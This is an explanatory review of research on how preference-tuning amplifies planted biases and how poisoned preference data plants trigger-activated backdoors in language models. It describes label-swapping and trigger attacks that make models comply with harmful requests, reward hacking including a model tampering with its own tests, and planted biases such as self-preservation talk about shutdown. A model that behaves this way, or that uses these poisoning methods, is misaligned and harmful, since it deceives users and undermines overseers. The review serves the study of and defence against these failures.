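A bias rate of 100 per cent means that preference-tuning spread the behaviour far beyond the prompts where the researchers had planted it. If tuning had only strengthened the triggered behaviour, so that every answer to a "can you" prompt mentioned AI while the rate on other prompts stayed at 11.8 per cent, the overall rate would have been about 29 per cent. Instead, the tuned models mentioned AI in reply to practically every prompt, which would have made a real backdoor easy to notice.

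The win rate (how often a judge prefers the tuned model's answer to the starting model's) rose along with the bias rate under all three methods. A developer who chose the best version of the model by win rate would therefore tend to choose one of the most biased. In one example from the PPO run, the model's answers went from harmful to helpful and safe, but they also mentioned AI more and more.

The rising win rate does not show that the tuned model was even as good as the original Qwen2.5-7B. It compares the tuned model with the starting policy, which the researchers had trained to give harmful advice most of the time.

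The penalty for moving away from the starting policy did almost nothing to restrain PPO. With β = 0.001, a lead of 0.01 points in score counts for as much as a full point does with β = 0.1. A heavier penalty would probably not have made the result much milder, because the difference in scores between the two kinds of answer was so large.

Best-of-N sampling raised the bias rate less because it can only select from answers that the policy already writes. Given the different rates with and without the trigger, sixteen draws could have raised it to at most about 89 per cent, but the measured rate was only 60 per cent. On some prompts, a keyword-free answer must have scored highest, and on others the policy may almost never have mentioned AI. With Llama 3.1 8B as the underlying model, best-of-N sampling raised the rate more, from 24.4 to 78.2 per cent, so the effect isn't specific to Qwen.

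### How the reward model scored the keyword

The pair counts suggest that the reward model could have learned to look for "AI" and little else. How strongly would it have rewarded the keyword if it had? Imagine a reward model that can see only whether an answer mentions AI, and call the extra score for doing so $\Delta$. Pairs in which both answers or neither answer mention AI tell it nothing, since their two scores are always equal. The rest of the loss is

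$$-\,0.4121\,\log\sigma(\Delta)\;-\;0.0012\,\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

which is smallest when $\sigma(\Delta)$ equals the keyword's share of wins in the mixed pairs, $0.4121/0.4133$, or 99.7 per cent. Solving for the extra score gives

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{41.21}{0.12} \approx 5.8$$

The researchers used matched pairs of answers to test what the real reward model had learned. They took 1,000 HH-RLHF prompts that were not used to train the reward model and had GPT-4.1-mini write two answers to each. The second was supposed to match the first in helpfulness, safety, length and every other respect, except that it mentioned AI frequently. The reward model gave the versions with the keyword an average score of 5.84 and those without it 5.23. This difference of 0.61 is about a tenth of the difference the keyword-only model would have learned. The version with the keyword scored higher in 76.9 per cent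 of pairs, and in 74.4 per cent when using the scores implied by the DPO-trained policy.

So the reward model had mostly learned to recognise quality. This makes sense because more than half of its training pairs did not contain the keyword, and only quality could explain those labels. Its scores for the tampering policy's answers also support this conclusion. Answers that mentioned AI averaged 6.57 and the others averaged −1.91, a gap of nearly 8.5 points. If the keyword alone is worth about 0.6 points, nearly all of that gap must come from the answers that mentioned AI being better in other ways.

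Even the advantage of 0.61 matters. By the formula for an ideally tuned policy with β = 0.1, it is enough to raise a trait from 20 per cent of answers to 99 per cent. In this experiment, two effects therefore favoured the keyword. The reward model gave slightly higher scores for the keyword itself, and much higher scores to the answers in which it happened to appear.

The first force may also help explain why PPO didn't eventually produce good answers without the keyword. Once nearly all of a model's answers are good, they differ little in quality, but those that mention AI still get a small bonus. The main experiment can't show how much each force contributed, so Hahm and colleagues ran further experiments with unbiased reward models and with models that lacked the correlation.

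### Checks on the judge

Hahm and colleagues tested whether GPT-4.1 simply favours mentions of AI by asking it to judge matched answers with and without the keyword. It preferred the version without the keyword 79.4 per cent of the time. Yet the reward model fitted to GPT-4.1's own rankings came to favour the keyword. GPT-4.1 had applied the same standards throughout, but it ranked answers that mentioned AI higher because the alternatives were worse.

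The researchers also compared GPT-4.1's rankings with those of two other models. Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between rankings that runs from −1 to +1, was 0.48 with Gemini 3 Pro and 0.51 with Claude Haiku 4.5. This means each model put about three in every four pairs of answers in the same order as GPT-4.1. That agreement is only moderate, but much of the disagreement must have been over answers of similar quality, because where GPT-4.1 had ranked an answer with the keyword first and one without it last, the other two models agreed in more than 99 per cent of cases.

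People made much the same choices. Hahm and colleagues recruited 20 people through Prolific, a website for hiring study participants, and gave each person 50 prompts with four answers apiece. The participants picked the best and worst answer to each prompt, using criteria adapted from GPT-4.1's instructions. The researchers discarded seven prompts for which someone had picked the same answer as both best and worst, leaving 993.

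In 36.05 per cent of these, the best answer mentioned AI and the worst did not. The reverse happened in 1.31 per cent, or 13 prompts. When only one of the two answers mentioned AI, people favoured that answer 96.5 per cent of the time, compared with 99.7 per cent for GPT-4.1. A reward model trained on the human choices, with the keyword as its only input, would score answers containing the keyword about 3.3 points higher, compared with 5.8 points if trained on GPT-4.1's choices. People's preference for the keyword was somewhat weaker than GPT-4.1's, but not by enough to change the outcome.

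Participants and GPT-4.1 chose the same best answer 54 per cent of the time and the same worst answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing. Only one person judged each prompt, so the survey can't show how much people would have disagreed with each other. The researchers also did not train a model on the human choices. The survey does rule out the possibility that the labels were lopsided only because the judge was an AI.

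### Nine other biases

Excessive mentions of AI would annoy users more than harm them. To test whether more harmful biases spread in the same way, Hahm and colleagues built a new tampering policy for each of nine other biases: three kinds of propaganda, promotion of three brands, and three instrumental goals. An instrumental goal is one that would help with almost any other goal, such as staying switched on. Safety researchers worry about such goals because capable AI systems with different aims might all pursue them.

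| Bias | What the biased answers did | Bias only in chosen answer | Bias only in rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism | claimed that women are superior to men | 39.73% | 1.07% |
| Militarism | praised military strength as a supreme virtue | 37.95% | 0.31% |
| Populism | contrasted virtuous ordinary people with corrupt elites | 41.56% | 0.20% |
| Tesla | promoted its products and services | 37.03% | 0.02% |
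| Nike | promoted its products | 39.10% | 0.16% |
| Coca-Cola | promoted its taste and quality | 38.65% | 0.06% |
| Self-preservation | stressed the losses if someone switched the AI off | 31.76% | 0.06% |
| Resource acquisition | asked for more information, data or resources | 43.36% | 1.46% |
| Cognitive enhancement | asked for feedback or about the user's approach | 42.32% | 0.23% |

The researchers counted brand promotion by searching for keywords and used an AI model to identify the other six biases. All nine biases increased after optimisation. The preference data looks much the same for all of them, as expected if the content of a bias hardly matters as long as it accompanies the better answers.

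GPT-4.1 ranked answers containing strong propaganda first, even though it was instructed to consider harmlessness. But the main alternative was an answer that told the user to do something dangerous, which is arguably worse than an otherwise sound answer that promotes militarism. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether annotators would tolerate propaganda if they could choose a decent answer without it, as they usually could in a real pipeline.

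The instrumental goals are milder than their names suggest. The researchers defined each goal by what the model wrote to the user, so the goals were not hidden, although a plain-language summary of the paper describes the tuned models as pursuing "hidden goals beyond what users asked for". "Resource acquisition" meant asking collaboratively for further information or resources that would improve the conversation. That could include an ordinary clarifying question, which a good assistant should often ask. "Cognitive enhancement" included asking the user for feedback.

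Self-preservation is closer to what people fear, because in those answers the model wrote about wanting to avoid deactivation and played up the cost of replacing the system. But the experiment gave it no opportunity to resist a shutdown, and a model that has learned to write such sentences might not resist if it had one.

### How realistic is the quality gap?

The tampering policy is what safety researchers call a model organism, a model deliberately given a flaw so that they can study it. Model organisms can be poor stand-ins for models that develop such flaws on their own. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026), an informal research note, tested several public collections and found that most of the models had become less consistent in their preferences and worse at following instructions. Some repeated their training material unprompted. In one group, 15 per cent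 of nearly 19,000 responses referred to a fictional AI system or laboratory from the training documents.

Readers of the note disputed how serious the damage was. One pointed out that a model trained to play a poetic or flattering character can be expected to do worse on a test of following precise instructions. A developer of one of the collections attributed its models' garbled reasoning to an unusual training format. Arcadia Alignment distinguishes between how severe a flaw is and how realistic it is. A severe flaw is a demanding test of possible defences, but researchers need a realistic one to learn how a flaw arises and what it looks like in practice.

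The flaw in the tampering policy is extremely severe and not very realistic. No developer would begin preference-tuning with a model that answers most requests by urging people to do harmful things. The training examples also contained no good answers without the keyword, so the model could produce one only by drawing on whatever remained of the original Qwen. Optimisation therefore had few good answers to reinforce except those that mentioned AI.

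Ordinary preference data is far less one-sided. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one of the two answers used a structured format such as a list, annotators chose it 65.5 per cent of the time; when only one was heavy with jargon, they chose it 54.4 per cent of the time. A reward model with only one of these features as input would add about 0.6 points for structure or 0.2 for jargon, compared with 5.8 for the keyword.

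HH-RLHF, the source of the prompts in the main experiment, shows a similar pattern. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used an automated method to find traits that distinguish the answers in a pair, then estimated how much each trait changes an answer's chance of being preferred, after adjusting for length. In HH-RLHF, giving direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question raised that chance by 7 percentage points, while complying with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14. The largest effect among the examples they list from five datasets was a 34-point drop for emphasising sustainability, in one dataset.

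Movva and colleagues' method compares pairs in which one answer has more of the trait with pairs in which the other answer does. The same comparison for the keyword, without adjusting for length, gives a difference of about 99 points. They left out questions with objectively correct answers, where differences in quality may be larger, but this is unlikely to explain the gap between their results and the keyword's.

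None of this makes the mechanism unrealistic. Hahm and colleagues ran a version in which the biased answers were only slightly better than the others, and the bias still increased. Reward models trained on ordinary data also pick up biases of roughly the same size as the 76.9 per cent preference for "AI" in the main experiment. When Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers to exaggerate one trait while keeping the rest as similar as possible, the models they tested preferred the more structured version 89.5 per cent of the time and the wordier version 60.1 per cent of the time.

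People liked the structured answers too, so that preference may be harmless. Jargon is a better parallel because annotators favoured it only slightly in the training data, yet on the rewritten answers the reward models' preferences for jargon differed from those of most human judges more than half the time.

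## Experiments that isolate the cause

The tampering policy had several unusual features. Its biased answers were far better than its other answers, a trigger phrase made the biased answers more likely, and the reward model had learned from the policy's own output. Hahm and colleagues repeated the experiment, changing one feature at a time to find out which mattered. Most of the repeats used best-of-N sampling.

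### Narrowing the quality gap

They trained two more policies with smaller differences in quality between the two kinds of answer. For the first, GPT-4.1-mini rewrote the harmful answers from the main experiment to mention "AI" several times while making them only slightly better. In an example from the paper, both answers suggest something risky, and the one that mentions AI is a little less harmful. For the second, GPT-4.1-mini wrote both kinds of answer from nearly identical instructions that asked for neutral quality.

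With the small gap, best-of-16 sampling raised the bias rate from 11.0 to 33.2 per cent. With the negligible gap, the rate did not rise. The preference pairs explain the difference:

| Quality gap | Keyword only in chosen answer | Keyword only in rejected answer | Mixed pairs won by the keyword |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large (main experiment) | 41.21% | 0.12% | 99.7% |
| Small | 22.56% | 0.66% | 97.2% |
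| Negligible | 5.74% | 9.21% | 38.4% |

In the last row, responses with the keyword lose more often than they win, which fits GPT-4.1's tendency to choose against the keyword in matched answers. Hahm and colleagues conclude that amplification requires a correlation between bias and quality. This holds only when the judge is neutral towards the trait or disfavours it, since a judge that favours the trait could reward it without any such correlation.

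The small gap produced labels almost as one-sided as the large one. Labels do not record the size of an advantage, so a slight but consistent advantage looks much like a huge one. This makes the result more worrying than "weak", the paper's word for this policy, suggests.

It also limits what the experiment can show about ordinary models. In the ordinary preference data described earlier, answers with a structured format won about 65 per cent of mixed comparisons and jargon-heavy answers won about 54 per cent. None of the three policies comes close to those figures. The small-gap policy also learned from pairs of bad answers, so the experiment did not test a model whose answers are all decent and whose best answers contain the trait slightly more often.

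*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways DPO can come to rely on an irrelevant feature. First, chosen answers may contain the feature more often than rejected ones. Second, differences in the feature may correlate with differences in real quality, so the feature partly predicts which answer is chosen. In the paper's analysis of simplified policies, which score an answer by a weighted sum of its features, both effects depend only on the kind of comparisons in the dataset, so collecting more of the same kind does not help.

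The simpler effect can be measured as the share of chosen answers with the keyword minus the share of rejected answers with it. This difference was 41 percentage points in the main experiment, 22 with the small gap and −3.5 with the negligible one.

### Removing the trigger and changing the prompts

To test whether the trigger was necessary, Hahm and colleagues left out the training stage that had tied the good, biased style to the phrase "can you". The resulting policy mentioned AI in 50.9 per cent of answers to prompts with the phrase and 48.3 per cent of answers to other prompts. The table shows how often it mentioned AI under best-of-N sampling, next to the highest rate that selection could reach from the same starting point. The last column gives the results for the Llama 3.1 8B version, which kept the trigger.

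| Draws (N) | Bias rate without a trigger | Ceiling | Llama version, with a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.4% | 45.4% | 24.4% |
| 2 | 65.0% | 70% | 38.6% |
| 4 | 81.6% | 91% | 55.4% |
| 8 | 93.6% | 99% | 66.4% |
| 16 | 97.2% | almost 100% | 78.2% |

The rates without a trigger stay close to the ceiling throughout. With two answers drawn per prompt, about half of all prompts should yield one answer that mentions AI and one that doesn't. For the rate to rise from 45.4 to 65.0 per cent, the reward model must have picked the answer that mentioned AI in about 90 per cent of those cases.

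In the main experiment, best-of-16 reached only 60 per cent. The trigger therefore seems to have limited amplification by making biased answers rare on most prompts, which left the reward model fewer to select.

The choice of prompts made little difference either. The pattern described earlier for UltraFeedback, where most of the biased pairs came from prompts without the trigger, also appears in the two other datasets that Hahm and colleagues tried:

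| Source of prompts | Prompts with the trigger | Keyword only in chosen answer | Keyword only in rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 20.06% | 41.21% | 0.12% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 11.58% | 37.75% | 1.28% |
| HelpSteer | 5.72% | 30.45% | 0.04% |
| UltraFeedback | 4.08% | 30.33% | 0.22% |

### Reward models that dislike the keyword

In all of these runs, the reward model had learned from the tampering policy's answers and might have come to favour the keyword as a result. Hahm and colleagues therefore replaced it with four public reward models that had not been trained on those answers: Skywork-Reward, SARM, URM and QRM. All four score well on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.

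In matched-pair tests, all four reward models preferred the version without the keyword, most of them by a wide margin. But when each one selected among the tampering policy's answers, the bias rate rose with the number of answers drawn. The score gaps in the table explain why. Each gap is the average score of answers with the keyword minus the average score of answers without it. Each reward model has its own scale, so the gaps are comparable only within a row.

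| Reward model | Matched pairs won by the keyword | Gap on matched pairs | Gap on the policy's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the tampered pairs | 76.9% | +0.61 | +8.48 |
| Skywork-Reward | 24.2% | −4.52 | +31.1 |
| SARM | 13.8% | −0.03 | +0.09 |
| URM | 12.9% | −1.57 | +6.54 |
| QRM | 30.3% | −0.36 | +1.02 |

The external models penalized the keyword, but they penalized harmful advice far more. The policy's harmful answers rarely mentioned AI, so the answers that did mention it scored higher.

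Dividing each gap by the standard deviation of the model's scores makes the rows comparable. On the policy's own answers, the reward model trained on the tampered pairs separated the two groups by about 2.2 standard deviations. Skywork-Reward, SARM and URM separated them by about two, and QRM by 1.3. Training on tampered data therefore added little to a separation that most good reward models would have made anyway.

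The earlier conclusion that most of the keyword's advantage came from quality was based on comparing the standard reward model's two gaps. That comparison is imperfect because the two sets of answers differ. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the matched pairs, and both answers in them were reasonably good. The keyword might add more than 0.61 points to the kind of answer the tampering policy writes.

Another comparison supports the same conclusion without relying on the 0.61. On the standard reward model, the matched answers without the keyword scored about 7.1 points higher than the policy's own answers without it, so quality alone can account for most of the 8.5-point gap. All four external models even gave GPT-4.1-mini's keyword-free answers a higher average score than the policy's biased ones. They would presumably have selected such answers if the policy had written them.

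Hahm and colleagues used the external models only for best-of-N sampling, which cannot produce a kind of answer that the policy never writes. It is unclear what would happen with PPO, which changes the policy. With a reward model that penalises the keyword, PPO might eventually find good answers without the keyword, or it might settle on the biased style early and stop exploring.

An older experiment may show the same effect without a planted correlation. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on data from which they had removed every answer containing a list. On 200 pairs of answers that differed only in whether they had a list, the reward model scored the version with a list higher 51 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. They then used it to label answers from an ordinary chat model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, and trained that model on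 the labels with DPO. The tuned model used lists more often than before. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that filtering the data is not enough to remove a bias. The increase would also be expected if the model's answers with lists tended to be better in other ways, but they did not check this.

### A biased reward with a clean model

The reverse test keeps the tampered preference data but uses policies without the correlation. Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, on 10,000 ordinary conversations. They trained reward models on the tampering policy's preference pairs, then used those reward models to tune the two clean models with PPO.

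At the checkpoint with the highest win rate, the share of answers mentioning AI had risen from 10.0 to 21.4 per cent for Qwen and from 11.0 to 15.0 per cent for Llama. PPO had raised the tampering policy's share to 100 per cent. If this test also used 500 prompts, as the main evaluation did, the Llama increase is about 20 answers, which is close to what chance alone could produce, but the Qwen increase is too large to be explained by chance.

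In theory, a bonus the size of the one in the main experiment should have had a much larger effect. Either the new reward models gave the keyword a smaller bonus, or training was still far from its optimum when win rate peaked. Further training might have produced a stronger bias.

It is also uncertain how clean the models were. Hahm and colleagues checked them by best-of-N sampling with SARM and found that the rate fell between 4 and 16 draws, from 15.6 to 13.4 per cent for Qwen and from 17.6 to 14.8 per cent for Llama. But they give no figure for a single draw, and both models began PPO with rates of only 10 or 11 per cent. If those figures are comparable, choosing the best of four answers raised the rate by about half, and further draws then lowered it. The clean models' better answers may have mentioned AI slightly more often, perhaps because chatbots tend to describe themselves as an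 AI when they refuse a harmful request. In that case, the biased reward did not cause all of the modest rise under PPO. A PPO run with an untampered reward model would have helped to settle this, but the paper does not report one.

To test how much tampered data it takes to bias a reward model, Hahm and colleagues mixed ordinary HH-RLHF pairs with pairs in which only the chosen answer mentioned AI. They trained reward models on mixtures with 0, 3 and 5 per cent of these biased pairs and used them for best-of-N sampling. Amplification emerged at 5 per cent and was about as strong as with the original tampered dataset.

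Adding more ordinary data to dilute the bias offers little protection, because only pairs in which the response with the keyword is rejected count against the keyword, and ordinary data contains few of them. The reward model still needs enough examples to learn the pattern, which may be why 3 per cent was too little.

A far smaller share of biased pairs can be enough when the two answers differ only in the biased feature. Zhang and colleagues added pairs that were identical except for their formatting to a dataset of 71,600 comparisons. When such pairs made up 0.14 per cent of the data, or about 100 pairs, the reward model's preference for lists rose from 51 to 71.5 per cent. At 0.7 per cent it reached 77.5, and the same share of pairs with bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5 to 88 per cent. In the tampered pairs, by contrast, the preferred answer is also of higher quality,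 so the reward model can attribute most of the preference to quality.

### Biases planted in a judge

The clean-model test didn't control the size of the bonus, so it leaves unclear how strong a biased reward can be. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) set the size directly in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. In rubric-based training, an AI judge scores each answer against a written list of criteria, and the score serves as the reward. This is not preference-tuning, because it uses no preference pairs, but it isolates the effect of a reward that favours an irrelevant trait.

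One judge scored each answer's quality from 0 to 1, and another checked for a chosen trait. An answer with the trait received an extra 0.5. The model being trained was Qwen3-4B. The training method, GRPO, compares a group of answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The prompts came from VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, or HealthBench, a set of medical questions. The experiments tested four biases on each set: favouring particular words, a warm tone with good wishes, self-praise and a rigid format.

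Six of the eight combinations led the policy to exploit the bonus. The policy trained on HealthBench with the word bias, for example, learned to end its answers with an invitation to "feel free" to ask more. The table shows when exploitation began and gives an odds ratio from the first 60 training steps, before any exploitation. This ratio compares the odds of the trait in successful answers with its odds in unsuccessful ones. A ratio above 1 means the trait was more common in successful answers.

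| Prompts | Planted bias | Early odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| VerInstruct | tone | – | never |
| HealthBench | tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| HealthBench | format | – | never |

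On each set of prompts, traits with a higher ratio took hold earlier. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary training for quality reinforces a trait that comes with success, which gives the policy more chances to discover the bonus. Six runs with one small model are weak evidence for this explanation, and the ratio does not account for how common each trait was initially.

The model learned to praise itself even though self-praise appeared mainly in unsuccessful answers. A large enough bonus can therefore outweigh a negative correlation with quality, just as the tampering policy's quality gap outweighed the lower scores that external reward models gave the keyword. The model trained with the self-praise bonus also did worse on HealthBench's own test, scoring 36.1 against 47.4 for one trained without any planted bias.

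A larger bonus made exploitation start earlier but had less effect on the outcome. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the start from step 133 to step 70 for the HealthBench word bias, and from step 316 to step 262 for the VerInstruct format bias. But once the format bias had reached 20 per cent of high-scoring answers, it took about 140 more steps to reach 30 per cent, regardless of the bonus. Qwen3-4B had difficulty producing this format even when explicitly asked, succeeding only 66 per cent of the time, compared with at least 95 per cent for the other traits.

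The model never developed two of the biases, the warm tone on VerInstruct and the rigid format on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues think the model produced these traits so rarely on those prompts that training seldom had an example to reward, and that much longer training might have changed the result. They did not test this hypothesis, for example by making the traits more common beforehand.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) independently supports the idea. The team trained very small language models on puzzle games in which the right action was sometimes rare. Each run learned the rare action everywhere or not at all. The best predictor of whether a run learned it was the expected number of groups of attempts in which the action would win, and about 35 such groups gave even odds. If that threshold applied to a chatbot trained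 with eight answers per prompt, a trait that appeared in one answer in 10,000 and always won would need about 44,000 groups in total. The threshold changed with the training settings, so this figure indicates only the rough scale.

A small amount of earlier training can remove this obstacle. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, 2026) let models either solve a maths problem or tamper with the test that checked the solution. The models learned to cheat when only 1 per cent of their supervised fine-tuning examples showed such tampering, and the cheating resurfaced during later reinforcement learning.

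### Two routes to amplification

These experiments show two routes by which tuning can strengthen an unwanted trait: a biased reward, which gives points for the trait itself, and a biased supply of answers, in which the trait comes with qualities that deserve points. The theory of the ideally tuned policy shows how they combine. Suppose that an answer's score is its quality $q$ plus a fixed bonus $\Delta$ if it has the trait. If the trait's rate is $p$ before tuning and $p'$ after it, then

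$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\;\cdot\; e^{\Delta/\beta}\;\cdot\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{\,q/\beta}\mid \text{trait}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{\,q/\beta}\mid \text{no trait}\big]}$$

The factor $e^{\Delta/\beta}$ is the effect of the biased reward, and the last fraction is the effect of the biased supply. Because they multiply, a large value of one can offset a small value of the other. With the external reward models, $\Delta$ was negative, but the fraction was large enough to outweigh it. With the clean models, the fraction should have been close to 1, leaving only the effect of the bonus. If $p$ is zero, neither factor can increase it, and $p$ was nearly zero for the traits that never took hold.

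In Hahm and colleagues' experiments, the biased supply was clearly the stronger route. It raised the bias rate against the preferences of four reward models, while the biased reward alone produced a modest rise in one clean model and a doubtful one in the other. But they had built an enormous quality gap into the policy, and the bonus the reward model learned was small by comparison. When Wang and colleagues made the bonus worth half of the whole quality scale, the biased reward prevailed even where the trait went with worse answers.

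An ordinary chatbot's answers differ much less in quality than the tampering policy's did, so even a small learned bonus could have a larger effect there than it did here.

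## Experiments with poisoned preference data

In Hahm and colleagues' main experiment, the bias came from the answers, and nobody falsified the labels. In preference poisoning, an outsider corrupts the data directly by reversing labels or adding preference pairs.

Researchers usually give the size of an attack as a share of the training data. In the attacks described here, that share ranges from 0.5 to 10 per cent, but the figures are hard to compare because the attackers control different things. An annotator can reverse a label but can't change the prompt or the answers. A data supplier can write the prompt, the answers and the label, and so can put a trigger in the prompt. An ordinary user who can only vote on answers has the least control.

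### Early attacks

In *RLHFPoison* (2024), Wang, Wu and colleagues studied an annotator who can reverse labels but cannot write text. Their attack, known as RankPoison, reversed about 5 per cent of the labels in a set of safety comparisons. After PPO, the model wrote longer answers, which cost more to generate, while its measured safety barely changed.

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2024) gave the attacker control of prompts too. They added a trigger to some prompts and reversed the labels, so that the harmful answer was marked as better. Poisoning 0.5 per cent of the data reduced the reward model's accuracy at recognising harmful answers to triggered prompts from 75 to 44 per cent. But about 5 per cent of the data had to be poisoned for the behaviour to carry through PPO into the policy, in models of up to 13 billion parameters.

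In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2024) wrote new preference pairs instead of relabelling old ones. The preferred answers were positive or negative about a named entity, such as a company. They trained models on answers selected by best-of-N sampling, and adding 1 to 5 per cent of these pairs to the preference data was enough to make the models mention the entity in the intended tone. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) built a standard test, *PoisonBench*, and ran it on more than twenty models. Larger models were not reliably harder to poison.

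Pathmanathan and colleagues (2025) found that training with PPO required at least 4 per cent poisoned data before a trigger produced harmful answers. When training with DPO, 0.5 per cent could be enough if the attacker picked the most influential pairs, so part of the eightfold difference comes from the choice of pairs.

How the two methods work may explain the rest. PPO, like the reinforcement learning in the biased-judge experiments, has little to reinforce if the policy rarely writes the harmful answer. DPO trains on the text of the preference pairs, whoever wrote it, so an attacker can use DPO to train a model on behaviour it would never have produced by itself.

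### Poison in two training stages

Most of this work looked at one training stage at a time. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) also let the attacker poison the data for the supervised fine-tuning that comes before preference-tuning. The attacker wanted a model that refuses harmful requests as usual but complies when a trigger phrase appears in the prompt.

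The team tested Llama 3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3 (1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters). Of the 24,500 fine-tuning examples, 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. To poison a refusal, they added the trigger to the prompt and replaced the refusal with a harmful answer. The preference pairs came from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. To poison a pair, they added the trigger and swapped the labels. They chose the poisoned examples at random in both stages. The success rate is the share of new harmful questions with the trigger attached that the final model gave a harmful answer to.

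Poisoning 2 per cent of the refusals, or 90 examples, gave a success rate of over 90 per cent straight after fine-tuning. Tuning on clean preference data, with either DPO or PPO, then reduced it to nearly zero. In Hahm and colleagues' experiments, honest labels instead strengthened a planted behaviour, probably because the keyword came with answers that won comparisons, whereas harmful answers tend to lose them.

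Poisoning the preference data as well changed the result. These are the success rates for Qwen3 1.7B after DPO:

| Refusal examples poisoned | Preference pairs poisoned | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| up to 4% | none | 0% |
| none | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| none | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues describe a "single-attacker illusion", in which each attack looks negligible when tested alone. With DPO, only the fine-tuning attack fits that description. Swapped preference labels did substantial damage on their own, at poisoning rates well below the 4 or 5 per cent needed in earlier studies of PPO.

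The paper also concludes that splitting a fixed total of 1.5 per cent poisoned data between the fine-tuning and preference stages works better than putting it all in the preference pairs. That total adds a percentage of the refusals to a percentage of the pairs, and the two sets differ greatly in size. The harmlessness part of HH-RLHF has about 42,500 training pairs. If the team used all of them, the attack on preference data alone took about 640 poisoned pairs, while the split attack took about 425 pairs and 22 or 23 fine-tuning examples. On that assumption, splitting reduced the number of poisoned examples by about 30 per cent, a stronger result than the equal percentages suggest. The success rate itself improved modestly, from 92.8 to 100 per cent.

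The illusion is much more convincing with PPO. Swapping 5 per cent of the reward model's training pairs produced almost no harmful answers, and neither did poisoning 2 per cent of the refusals. When the attacker did both, the success rate rose sharply in the larger models. Qwen3 1.7B resisted even the combined attack. (The paper is inconsistent on this point, since it also labels a grid of successful PPO attacks as results for Qwen3 1.7B.)

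One would expect this if PPO can only amplify behaviour that already occurs. Thousands of refusal examples had made harmful answers very rare, so a reward model that scored them highly rarely received one. The poisoned fine-tuning examples made such answers common whenever the trigger appeared. Training with a clean reward model then reduced them, while training with a poisoned one preserved them. This might also help explain why 5 per cent was enough for Rando and Tramèr but not here, if their starting models refused less consistently.

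The combined attacks used the same trigger in both stages, so they require either one attacker with access to both datasets or two who have agreed on a trigger. Sanderson and colleagues also tried a different trigger in each stage, poisoning 1 per cent of Llama's refusals and either 1 per cent of its DPO pairs or 3 per cent of its reward model's pairs. They measured the effect with a clean reward model, which gives harmful answers low scores. After DPO, answers averaged 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the fine-tuning trigger and −5.23 with the preference trigger. After PPO, the fine-tuning trigger had no measurable effect and the preference trigger had almost none. Two independent attackers would therefore seem to gain much less than one who can poison both stages.

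The order of the stages matters too. When the team tuned Llama with clean DPO and then with PPO on a poisoned reward model, the DPO stage largely suppressed the behaviour planted in fine-tuning, and PPO did not restore it. Behaviour planted during DPO, however, persisted into PPO.

### Preferences that models learn but seldom act on

In an October 2026 experiment, DPO was much harder to exploit. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied attackers who offer developers a dataset that improves their model's score on a benchmark, a standard test of model quality, but also plants a hidden behaviour. Most of their experiments used supervised fine-tuning, and the hidden behaviour appeared in 82 to 100 per cent of held-out cases. They then tried the same attack with preference data.

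The experiments started from two public models, Pythia 2.8B and Qwen2.5 7B, that other developers had already fine-tuned on HH-RLHF. Each model then received one pass of DPO on HH-RLHF pairs, a tenth of which were poisoned. The trigger was the subject of artificial intelligence, and the planted behaviour was to express a negative view of it without being asked. In each poisoned pair, the chosen answer expressed such a view, and the rejected answer gave similar information without it.

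| Measure | Pythia 2.8B, before and after | Qwen2.5 7B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training pairs in which the model finds the chosen answer more likely | 6.5% → 98.7% | 1.3% → 99.6% |
| Negative answers to new prompts about AI | 1% → 30% | 1% → 7% |
| Helpfulness score | 39.4 → 40.4 | 58.2 → 76.5 |

Both models learned the poisoned preference almost perfectly on the training pairs, but their answers to new prompts mostly did not reflect it. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because DPO trains a relative preference. Any particular long answer has a tiny probability. If the chosen answer starts at 10⁻⁴⁰ and the rejected one at 10⁻³⁸, training that cuts the rejected answer to 10⁻⁴² reverses the model's preference without making the chosen answer more likely, so the model still writes something else.

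The experiment can't confirm this, because the two measurements differ in more than one way. The preference test used pairs from training, while the writing test used new prompts. If the models had memorised the training pairs without learning the general rule, the results would look the same. Testing the preference on new pairs would have distinguished between these explanations.

The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is loose for a similar reason. When the researchers used the subject of AI as a trigger in supervised fine-tuning, the model only had to label a text's sentiment, which is much easier than volunteering an opinion in a written answer. Each result also comes from a single training run.

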